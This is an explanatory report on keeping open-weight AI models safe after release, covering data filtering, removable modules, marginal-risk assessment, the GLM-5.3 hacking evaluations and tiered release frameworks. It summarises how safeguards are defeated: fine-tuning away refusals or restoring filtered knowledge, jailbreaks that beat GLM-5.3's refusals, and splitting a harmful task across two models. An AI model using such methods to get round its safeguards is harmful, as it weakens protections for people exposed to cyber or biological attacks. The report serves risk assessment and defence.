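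The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit-breaking, a defence that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous topics.

Even so, 10,000 steps is a modest obstacle in absolute terms. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain. Their attack used biology texts that other researchers had collected as part of a wider project costing more than $200,000. That cost would stop most individuals, but the attacker in OpenAI's study could afford it.

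#### Does filtering work in larger models?

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and not very capable for their size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how the effect of filtering changes with scale, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they filtered individual tokens, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, although the largest open-weight models are more than a thousand times bigger than the largest one they tested.

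Data filtering appears to have been less effective for gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of several other biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data was not reduced in the same way. After both models were trained to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Half of a dataset may still be enough for a large model to learn from. A developer's statement that it "filtered the data" therefore means little without details of what it removed and a test of the result.

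Developers of specialised biology models also rely on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes many viral proteins. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) points out that such a model might still have learned the missing knowledge indirectly from related data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) still described the tamper resistance of filtered biology models as untested, and set out to measure how much it takes to restore what filtering removed. Results from language models may not apply to biology models.

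#### Information supplied later

Filtering training data controls what a model knows at release, but users can give it information afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit-breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

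How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if an attacker can find the information with a search tool, the model may offer little extra help. But human experts are better than novices at finding and understanding technical papers, and Casper and colleagues think the same could be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search engine would still be less useful to an attacker than one that had learned the subject. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

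Filtering works best against dangers that depend on precise knowledge found in relatively few documents. It has done much less to prevent toxic language, which a model can produce without specialist knowledge, and it is harder to apply to hacking, which overlaps with ordinary programming and cyber defence.

Some researchers have tried to strengthen filtering. O'Brien and colleagues added false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' test scores. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success in *DETER*, where they actively suppressed medical knowledge throughout the main training run. To match an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-weight model needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as a filtered model did. If a similar ratio held for dangerous subjects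 in large models, collecting enough data would be a serious obstacle.

### Removable modules

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. Anthropic calls it "a blunt instrument" because a developer that wants one model with advanced virology knowledge and one without has to train them separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes a way to get both from a single training run.

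The GRAM method adds a small module for each sensitive subject to the main body of the model. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the main body learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights and keep the complete version for approved users.

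Roland and colleagues tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They expressed each model's performance as a compute ratio:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{training an ordinary model needs to match the modified one}}{\text{the ordinary model's full training}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the modified model performs as well as the ordinary one, so a developer wants a high ratio on general subjects and a low one on deleted subjects. GRAM came close to filtering on both, in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data by subject, GRAM did better than filtering, with a ratio of 0.60 on the deleted subjects compared with 0.85, because filtering had let the unlabelled hazardous text through. Fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of the unlearning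 method that the researchers tested for comparison.

The attack in this study was weak, however. It used about half a million tokens of fine-tuning text, roughly 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover part of the missing ability. They also warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate dangerous skills from useful ones when the two overlap heavily. They have not tested GRAM on models as large as the leading ones.

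They also did not know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would spread the knowledge beyond its module. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) offers some evidence that it need not. The method applies to models made up partly of "experts", which are groups of weights. Only some experts are active for each token. The method concentrates hazardous knowledge in particular experts, which the developer removes before release. The paper reports that the knowledge stayed in those experts during instruction training.

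In July 2026, Anthropic described modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic helped develop the method and so has an interest in it, but it would be useful to any developer that wants to publish weights without publishing every ability. The developer would still have to guard the complete version, since a thief who copied it would also get the modules deleted from the published one.

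### What evaluators still cannot measure

Even after a developer has filtered its training data, deleted a module and attacked the resulting model, an outside evaluator would struggle to say how dangerous the model could become. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, several of which affect this judgement.

Evaluators do not know which attacks to try. Most studies of tamper resistance use fine-tuning, although people can also weaken safeguards by merging or compressing models. Small changes in an attack's settings can determine whether a defence holds. Researchers also lack a common measure of how much effort an attack takes. Some count training steps, others count tokens or computing power, and none of these measures includes the work of finding suitable data.

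Examining the training data can't establish that a model will stay safe either. Models can sometimes infer a general fact from scattered clues, so a model might gain a dangerous ability from individually harmless documents. An evaluator may also have to trust what the developer says it filtered out. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a developer left certain data out, but producing them for a large training run currently takes far too much computing power.

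Developers publish little evidence about whether their open-weight models stay safe after release. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned curating training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of deliberate tampering, and none of the ten mentioned training to resist it. Some developers may have done work they did not describe, but outsiders cannot rely on unpublished tests.

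### What "safe" can still mean

A closed service can be called safe if its provider reliably stops a capable model from doing harm, but an open-weight model can be called safe only if its abilities are limited. Its developer might claim that an expert team with a million dollars could not raise the model above a certain score in biology. Such a claim needs a margin of error, but it lasts longer than a claim about refusals because removing the safeguards is not enough to make it false.

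Suppose a government considers a model too dangerous above a score of 60 on some test, and the developer's strongest attack reaches 50. The developer adds 3 points for random variation in the test and 4 for attacks it did not try. It adds another 6 because people will have better tools and data in later years:

$$50 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 63$$

The model's measured score is below the limit, but the developer cannot call the model safe to release. These figures are all invented. The allowance for future progress is the hardest to estimate. The provider of a closed model can leave out most of that allowance because it can test the model again next year and withdraw it if necessary. Tse and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models for a similar reason.

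The margin matters little for a model that scores 15 on the same test, because publishing it would still be right even if that score were 40 points too low. Expensive worst-case tests are therefore most useful for the few models near the limit, where a ten-point error could change the decision.

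## When one capability serves both attack and defence

A careful developer can estimate how good its model might become at finding software flaws, even in an attacker's hands, but that estimate does not settle whether to publish the weights. A criminal can use the model to find a flaw and break into a hospital's network, but the hospital's engineers can use it to find the same flaw and fix it. The outcome depends on what each side could already do without the model and on how fast the hospital can repair its software.

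### Safety and context

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying how and where people will use it. Their simplest example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone a malicious link or attachment. The email itself may only remind the recipient of a deadline and ask them to open a file. The harm is in the file, which the model has no access to, so a developer could not reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails altogether.

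They found the same difficulty in other fields. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask ordinary questions about synthetic biology. A propagandist doesn't need a model that lies, because true but misleading stories can do more damage than false ones. Research they cite found that such stories contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones. An honest model could summarise the true stories, and the propagandist could then add the misleading context.

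Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They allow exceptions for outputs that are harmful in themselves, including sexual images of children. They see one clear safety advantage in closed models, which is that a provider can review hundreds of requests from one account and judge the user's intentions much better than from a single request.

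A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of these points but rejects the blanket claim. Some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and developers need skill to decide which. Later work on data filtering supports the reply, because a model that never learned virology cannot explain it, whatever purpose the user claims.

The phishing example is also dated. A model that carries out a whole attack has far more context than one that writes a single email, and by the time it is copying a company's files it has plenty of evidence about what is happening. But security firms break into networks at the owners' request every day, and a user can lie about having permission, so the extra context helps the model only if that context is true.

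Testing models one at a time can also miss the danger of using them together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that a person can split a harmful job between two models. A strong model that refuses harmful requests does the difficult parts, which look innocent on their own, and a weaker model with fewer restraints does the easy but openly harmful parts. The pair succeeded much more often than either model alone. The risk from a weak open-weight model therefore depends partly on which closed models are available.

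### Measuring what a release adds

If safety depends on context, an assessor has to compare the world after a release with the world without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to do this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their framework has six steps, shown here for a gang that wants to extort money from hospitals:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack whom and how. The gang would use an open-weight model to find flaws in hospital software.
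2. Estimate the existing risk. The gang can already search for flaws by hand, run ordinary scanning tools or buy access from other criminals.
3. List the existing defences, such as antivirus software, backups and regular updates.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning how many more successful attacks the gang could carry out with the model, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk. The software's makers might run the same model on their own code.
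6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how quickly hospitals install updates.

People often skip the second and third steps. A demonstration that a model can find a flaw is weak evidence of added risk if a free scanning tool can find the same flaw. When Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the framework in 2024, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated flaw-finding but substantial for sexual images of real people made without their consent.

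Marginal risk soon became the usual standard. NTIA adopted it that July, and OpenAI used it in deciding to publish gpt-oss. It is hard to apply because the answer depends on which baseline is chosen. In June 2026, Axios noted that, even without such a model, researchers could already find many of the bugs Mythos was finding, and the security firm Aisle claimed that its own system beat Mythos on several tests. A public copy of Mythos might therefore have added little for an expert, but a novice who could not have found those bugs without it would have gained much more.

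Closed models are also an unreliable baseline, because testers usually switch off the filters that criminals have to get past. A fair comparison would count only what criminals could get from the closed model with the filters on, after paying for failed attempts and risking a ban.

The 2024 judgement about flaw-finding also soon became outdated, because it applied to models that could not yet build complete attacks on their own. An assessment of marginal risk therefore needs to state when it was made.

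### How small additions accumulate

Özcan and colleagues' objection to the gpt-oss study, that the baseline moves with every release, becomes stronger when the additions compound. Suppose five developers publish models in turn, each adding 8% to the risk left by the one before. If the risk starts at 100, it goes to 108, then 117, 126, 136 and finally 147:

$$100 \times 1.08^5 \approx 147$$

Suppose five developers each release a model, and each release raises the existing risk by 8%. Every developer can truthfully report a small addition, and a regulator who allows anything below 10% will approve all five, even though together they raise the risk by 47%. After nine such releases, the risk will have doubled.

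A regulator could instead measure every release against the same starting point. With a limit of 25% above the original level, the first two models would pass and the third would fail. But the third developer could fairly complain that its model added no more than the others, which had already used most of the allowance. Refusing the third release also would not reverse the 17% increase from the first two. If the fourth developer is in a country with no such rule, the refusal may delay the further increase by only a few weeks.

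A developer deciding whether to publish today needs the marginal figure, since it can't undo other people's releases, while a government deciding how much to spend on hospital security needs the total. A single review can and should record both, because a long run of small additions is a sign that the next decision may come too late.

Open-weight models' scores rose much more steeply in the summer of 2026. On ExploitBench, the best open-weight score that CAISI recorded rose from 24% (GLM-5.2) to 32% (Kimi K3) and then to 61.1% (GLM-5.3). GLM-5.3's weights came out less than three months after GLM-5.2's. The set-ups may have differed between assessments, and a test score does not measure harm. Still, comparing each model only with the one before it would have understated the change since June.

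### What testers found in GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company published the weights in late August, and two American assessments followed in September, one from CAISI and one from Anthropic. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, put their figures together:

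| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete attacks only | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of open-source programs | 4% | Mythos Preview, 6% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best American score, 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym, another test of building attacks | 9.4% | Best American score, 44.4% |

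GLM-5.3 looks almost equal to the restricted Mythos Preview in Anthropic's figures, and the difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be chance. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero on Anthropic's other test, and Fasano and colleagues took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking, but put it about four months behind the best American models. The two assessments fit together better than the numbers suggest. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, and CAISI compared it with the best models available in September. They also scored ExploitBench differently. Anthropic counted complete attacks in single attempts, whereas CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial progress. If a model has a 12% chance of success each time, and its attempts are independent,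 it will succeed at least once in three attempts 32% of the time:

$$1 - 0.88^3 \approx 32\%$$

Anthropic also gave the model to its own security researchers. One had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and supervised it for less than an hour. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, a smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. That run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

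Other testers reached broadly similar conclusions, so it would be hard to dismiss the model's ability as Anthropic's invention. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute put GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code at more than twice that of GLM-5.2, according to the 日本時事新聞 news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Epoch AI used the model to build a web page that stole files from people who visited it in Firefox.

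Anthropic's claim about safeguards needs more careful treatment. GLM-5.3 refuses a plain request to attack a critical system. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues tried simple techniques for getting past its refusals, 50 times each, and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. None of the techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The simulation ran no code, as The Decoder pointed out, so it measured whether the model would help, not whether an attack would have worked.

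The comparison with Claude fairly describes what an attacker faces. It is a less useful measure of how carefully Z.ai trained its model, because two of the three techniques need access that Anthropic does not give its customers. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing time to remove the refusals altogether, and estimated that an experienced team could do it for $1,200. According to Vonk, modified versions were online within days of the release.

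### The parties' interests

Anthropic sells closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk points out that Anthropic's report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, a request that could be both sincere and convenient. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* records that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already warned publicly about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills three days after Z.ai's announcement. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricts American exports to Z.ai and has a stake in showing that American models lead.

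Axios reported that Z.ai presented the release as an "open shield" for defenders but conceded that it could not control what people did with the model afterwards. The company wants customers, so it had good reason to publicise the flaws it found. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Some were about 40 years old.

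This gives readers reason to put the most trust in findings that are awkward for whoever published them, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. Anthropic, for example, conceded that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders. Z.ai, which wanted people to download the model, warned that it was capable enough to justify holding back the weights.

### What happened after the release

Nathan Lambert, who writes in favour of open models, replied to the alarm on 6 October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month. He saw little evidence that much had changed. He also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. In his view, there would have been more attacks, but the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He contrasted this with earlier warnings, including the podcaster Rob Wiblin's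 prediction that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

Lambert was right that people who predict a disaster should accept a test of the prediction. But a month is short. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that GLM-5.3 will lead to serious attacks. If it does, let *q* be the chance that the public would have heard about one, traced to this model, by early October. After a quiet month, the observer's estimate should fall to

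$$\frac{0.5\,(1-q)}{0.5\,(1-q) + 0.5}$$

If *q* is 80%, the estimate drops to 17%, so the quiet month is strong evidence. If *q* is 20%, the estimate drops only to 44%. The lower value of *q* seems more realistic because criminals need time to build a new tool into their operations, victims often discover a break-in late, and an investigator may have no way to tell which model somebody ran on a private machine.

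The same problem affects another of Lambert's points. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) cites his observation that public reports attribute most known attacks involving AI to closed models rather than open ones. As Bengio and colleagues note, much of that record comes from AI companies' own security teams. Those teams can see only what happens on their own services, so closed models would dominate the reports even if criminals used both kinds equally.

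A wave of critical vulnerabilities in October became known as "Black October", and thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains its software. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability rather than collapse.

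These events are weak evidence about GLM-5.3 in either direction. As Lambert points out, hackers have robbed cryptocurrency firms for many years, so the Binance theft is weak evidence of new harm from AI. The model also cannot have caused earlier incidents. R Street Institute's *Freer is Safer* (2026) mentions a swarm of AI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July, a month before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

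Vulnerability counts are more informative, though they don't separate open models from closed ones. Lambert describes the rise in vulnerabilities as exponential and expects it to take a long time to level off. Searches by both defenders and attackers raise the count, so it measures how fast people find flaws better than how much harm follows. He also reported that the chaos had so far been confined to organisations that run large digital products. That limited spread fits an acceleration better than a disaster, though he warned that it could change.

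### When wide access helps defenders

Axios reported that Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open-weight models, has used GLM-5.2 for defence. A downloaded copy of a model is private and permanent, which helps a company investigating a break-in. Using one also lets the company avoid filters that can't distinguish an engineer studying an attack from the person who launched it.

The marginal test applied to the risk should also apply to the defensive benefit. A large bank can apply for access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's restricted hacking models, so an open-weight model may add little to its defences. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program, or a hospital in a country that American companies don't serve, may have no other way to get such a model. But the hospital also needs security staff who can act on the flaws the model finds.

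Speed of repair matters more than anything else in hacking. Let *d* be the day a defender finds a flaw, *a* the day an attacker finds it and *r* the number of days needed to write a repair and get users to install it. The users are exposed for

$$E = \max(0,\; d + r - a)$$

days. Suppose that without AI a defender finds the flaw on day 100 and an attacker on day 150, and repair takes 60 days. The users are exposed for 10 days. A powerful model now makes both sides ten times faster at finding flaws, so the defender finds this one on day 10 and the attacker on day 15. Repair still takes 60 days:

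$$10 + 60 - 15 = 55$$

In this example, which uses invented figures, equal access and an equal speed-up leave users much worse off, even though the defender still finds the flaw first. Users would be fully protected only if repair took five days or less. The example shows why finding thousands of flaws, as Project Glasswing's partners did, is only a first step towards protecting anyone.

Defenders are better placed with new software, because its maker can run the model on the code and fix the flaws before release, without having to persuade millions of people to install an update. Attackers then see only a program that has already been through the check they would run. Wide access to flaw-finding models should therefore help defenders most with new, well-maintained software that updates itself, and hurt them most with old equipment that is hard to update, such as a water utility's control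 systems.

#### The rest of the attack

A break-in takes more than a software flaw, and Lambert and Saxe draw opposite conclusions from this. Lambert notes that the Firefox attack would work only if a hacker also set up a malicious website and got people to visit it, and he thinks the need for several things to go right limits the harm. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, agrees that no single task holds back most criminal groups, but thinks a privately run model could help with many tasks at once. A gang could supervise a team of AI agents through the stages of an attack with no provider watching.

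They disagree about how much of an attacker's work a model speeds up. If writing the attack code takes 20% of a gang's working time, a model that makes only that task ten times faster saves the gang 18% of its time. A model that makes every task ten times faster saves 90%. Tests such as ExploitBench measure only the code-writing task. The long simulated attacks run by AISI and Irregular are closer to Saxe's concern, and GLM-5.3 still failed most of those scenarios.

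A writer in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should put more effort into securing public and private systems than into guardrails and export bans. This advice does not depend on who is right, and for hacking it is good advice, because fixing a security flaw protects against every model that could exploit it. It is weaker as an argument against ever delaying a release, because fixes take time and a delay gives defenders more of it.

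### Why biology may favour attackers

In July 2026 many technology companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with much of it in a reply that Anthropic published, but he rejected the claim that broad access to a capability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He worried most about biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid vaccines.

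In the formula above, Amodei is arguing that *r* is very large. A model might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients. No one can protect the human body in advance against every possible virus, whereas an engineer can remove known flaws from a program. Faster discovery therefore helps defenders much less in biology than in software.

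Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contains the best counterargument. They wrote that the information that alarmed people in 2024 was already on the internet, and that the hard parts of making a biological weapon are physical. An attacker must obtain materials, grow a pathogen without killing it or becoming infected, and find a way to spread it. Companies that sell laboratory supplies or made-to-order DNA can refuse suspicious customers, whatever model those customers use. If these obstacles still stop attackers, a very knowledgeable model adds little risk.

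These arguments may be weaker against a model that can guide somebody through the practical work. AI Snake Oil itself criticised an OpenAI study for measuring only whether a model helped people find information, and not whether it helped them get the other things they would need. The dispute depends on how much a novice with a good model can accomplish in a laboratory, which nobody has established. Amodei has a commercial interest in restrictions on his competitors, but he wanted testing before release, rather than his own fears, to settle whether attackers or defenders gain.

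### Evidence that would settle the question

Different findings would matter in different fields, and an assessor can name most of them in advance:

| Field | Evidence for wide release | Evidence for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Users install repairs before attacks begin, and defenders with the model beat attackers who have it too | Attacks on known flaws increase faster than repairs, and investigators trace them to privately run models |
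| Biology | Novices with the model do no better at practical laboratory work than novices with a search engine | Novices with the model complete steps that the others cannot, and suppliers' checks fail to stop them |
| Phishing | Email filters catch as many fraudulent messages as before | Losses rise even where organisations use good filters |
| Sexual images without consent | Other tools already produce the same images as cheaply and easily | The new model makes them cheaper or more convincing, and websites cannot remove them in time |

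Researchers could gather much of the evidence on hacking within months. They could have a team of attackers and a team of defenders compete on a realistic network, first with both teams using the same open-weight model and then with neither using it. If the attackers won 30% of the contests without the model and 45% with it, the model would have favoured attack in that setting. AISI could not measure this because its simulated networks had no human defenders. Researchers should run the contests on both a modern network and an old one that its owners cannot update, since the results may differ.

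Biology needs a different approach because governments can't wait for incidents. A long period without any would offer little reassurance, since the next month could bring a pandemic. Researchers can instead ask novices to carry out harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills as making a dangerous pathogen, and give half of them the model. Even a good trial would miss some of the danger. If one person in 10,000 could make such a pathogen with a model's help, a trial with 200 participants would almost certainly not include one of those people, so a government would also have to consider how many people might try.

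## Release tiers based on assessed risk

The assessor must then use that evidence to decide how much access to allow, and the options go beyond publishing the weights or keeping them private. A developer can let selected researchers download the model, let them work with it on the developer's computers, or sell it as a hosted service for a few months before releasing the weights. Two proposals, one from Brussels and one from Beijing, are meant to match these kinds of access to the risk a model poses.

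### Openness that depends on evidence

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want developers to open a model only as far as the evidence of its safety allows. Under the scheme they proposed in July 2025, most models could stay fully open, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but would clearly benefit science, the developer would restrict access to it. The developer could let credentialed researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data, or provide a sandbox where researchers experiment with the model without holding the weights. If even restricted access were not safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

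Özcan and colleagues propose that AI safety institutes, government bodies such as Britain's AISI, set the thresholds instead of developers. They chose the institutes because formal international standards take too long to write. Specialists in fields like biology would help define the threats. One precedent is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific advisers regularly review new chemistry that could affect the ban on these weapons. The institutes could also work with intelligence agencies, using classified knowledge of real attackers to design tests and publishing only general guidance.

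A developer could submit a safety case, a structured argument of a type AISI has promoted, to show that a model belongs in a more open tier. The developer makes a precise claim, for example that a novice with the model does no better at growing a pathogen than a novice with a search engine. It then presents its tests and explains why they support the claim, so an evaluator can challenge either the evidence or the reasoning. Better safeguards could move a model to a more open tier later, but no one can reverse that move once the weights are public.

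The scheme doesn't yet fix the number of tiers or the scores that separate them, and the experts it relies on may disagree. Özcan and colleagues give the example of two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies examined specialised design tools, such as those for engineering proteins, and found that these could not produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. RAND, a research organisation, examined general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both organisations thought an attacker would still need considerable expertise. But an institute might settle for monitoring if it relied on the first report and restrict access at once if it relied on the second.

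### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 is much more detailed. It covers only open-weight models that approach or match the best models in a dangerous field, so it would exempt nearly every model on Hugging Face. It adapts a general framework from July 2026, which sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning, in areas such as hacking and biological weapons.

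Assessors judge a release on four dimensions. One is the deployment environment, meaning where people will run the model and who oversees it there. A provider controls this environment for its hosted service, but a downloaded model may end up in a hospital, in a bank or on a machine that someone has rented under a false name.

The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, including accidents and faults in the model itself. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of people: ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks, skilled developers with one powerful machine, professional teams that can retrain the whole model, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. These groups can help one another. For example, once a professional team has removed a model's refusals and shared the result, an ordinary user can download it.

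Enabling capability is what the model can do to help someone cause a particular harm, especially at any step that would otherwise stop an attacker. For an open-weight model, assessors should measure what the model could do after a well-resourced team fine-tuned it. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand an attack and recover. It is higher when, for example, hospitals update their software quickly or DNA suppliers check their customers. Open weights can improve resilience by giving defenders the same model attackers have.

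The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country with well-maintained computer systems and unacceptable in one without. But weights posted on a public website are available in both countries, and the framework gives no rule for whose resilience should count. A cautious developer would have to consider the least resilient society that attackers might plausibly target.

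#### Why the threshold is lower

A closed provider's filters, monitoring and bans reduce the risk, so the provider can offer a more capable model before the danger becomes unacceptable. Publishing the weights gives all four kinds of people access to the model at once, and the developer cannot give defenders access while keeping criminals out. Tse and colleagues therefore want assessors to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability. They accept that the threshold might rise over time if outside users prove good at finding and reporting threats.

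Tse and colleagues base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit. One that equals them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs only simpler checks. Tse and colleagues don't define "well below", so it is unclear whether theter‌m covers GLM-5.3, which CAISI put about four months behind the best American models.

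Developers should also repeat the relevant tests after any important change to a model's training, tools or method of release. For example, further training of GLM-5.2 produced GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high for building attacks, so an assessment of the older model would have been badly out of date.

#### The three zones

The assessment puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Assessors' judgement | Decision |
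|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is acceptable, even from versions without safeguards | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and hosting sites | Restrict or stage the release, for example by admitting vetted researchers or offering an API while evaluation continues |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

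In the yellow zone, open and closed models need very different treatment. Under the general framework, a provider can manage a closed yellow model by checking customers' identities, filtering requests and overseeing where people use it. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy, so the developer of an open-weight model has to reduce the risk before publishing the weights or limit who gets them. If assessors later move a published model into the red zone, its developer cannot withdraw it, and other people have to limit the damage.

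### The same model as a service and as a download

Suppose a developer has a new coding model that knows little about biology but is good at attacking old hospital software. The developer tests it on 50 attacks. With the filters of the planned hosted service switched on, the model completes six, even when testers use the best jailbreaks they can find. After the developer's own team fine-tunes the weights for hacking, it completes 27. Hospitals need about 45 days to install a repair. The framework doesn't supply the figures or the final judgement, but an assessor might reason like this:

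| | Hosted service | Download |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | The developer's servers, with filters and logs | Any suitable computer, with whatever filters its owner chooses |
| Threat source | Customers whom the developer can ban | All four kinds of people, including users of stripped copies |
| Enabling capability | 6 of 50 attacks | 27 of 50 attacks |
| Societal resilience | Slow repairs, but the developer can block a new technique | Slow repairs, though more defenders can use the model |
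| Zone | Green | Yellow |
| Decision | Open the service to customers | Hold the weights, and let vetted partners test the model |

The verdicts differ mainly because the assessment of the service covers the model together with its filters, while the assessment of the download covers anything people can make from the weights. The lack of monitoring of downloaded copies also makes each successful attack more worrying. Resilience is nearly the same in both columns, and in one respect it favours the download.

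The download and the filtered service would get the same rating if the model were much weaker or much stronger. If malicious fine-tuning raised the score only to three, both would be green. If the filtered service could itself carry out attacks that cross a red line, both would be red. The download could also become green without any change to the weights if hospitals began installing patches within a day.

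An assessor could count the same danger twice. Suppose the limit is 30 attacks for a hosted model and 20 for a downloadable one. The fine-tuned model completes 27, so it fails the download limit but would pass the hosted one. The download limit is lower partly because people can modify the weights, but the score of 27 already includes the effect of modification. Some reduction is still justified because downloaded models can't be monitored or recalled and tools may improve, but perhaps not the full ten. A developer could make the opposite mistake by testing the weights with their refusals intact. If the model then completed 14 attacks, it would pass the download limit, although anyone could fine-tune it to complete 27.

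### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a staged release about three months before the framework appeared. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 and said the weights would follow in about two weeks. The company wrote in the model card that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected" during training. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 found and confirmed flaws slightly more often than Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 (84.5% compared with 83.8%). It was much weaker at turning flaws into attacks, completing 130 tasks in six hours compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

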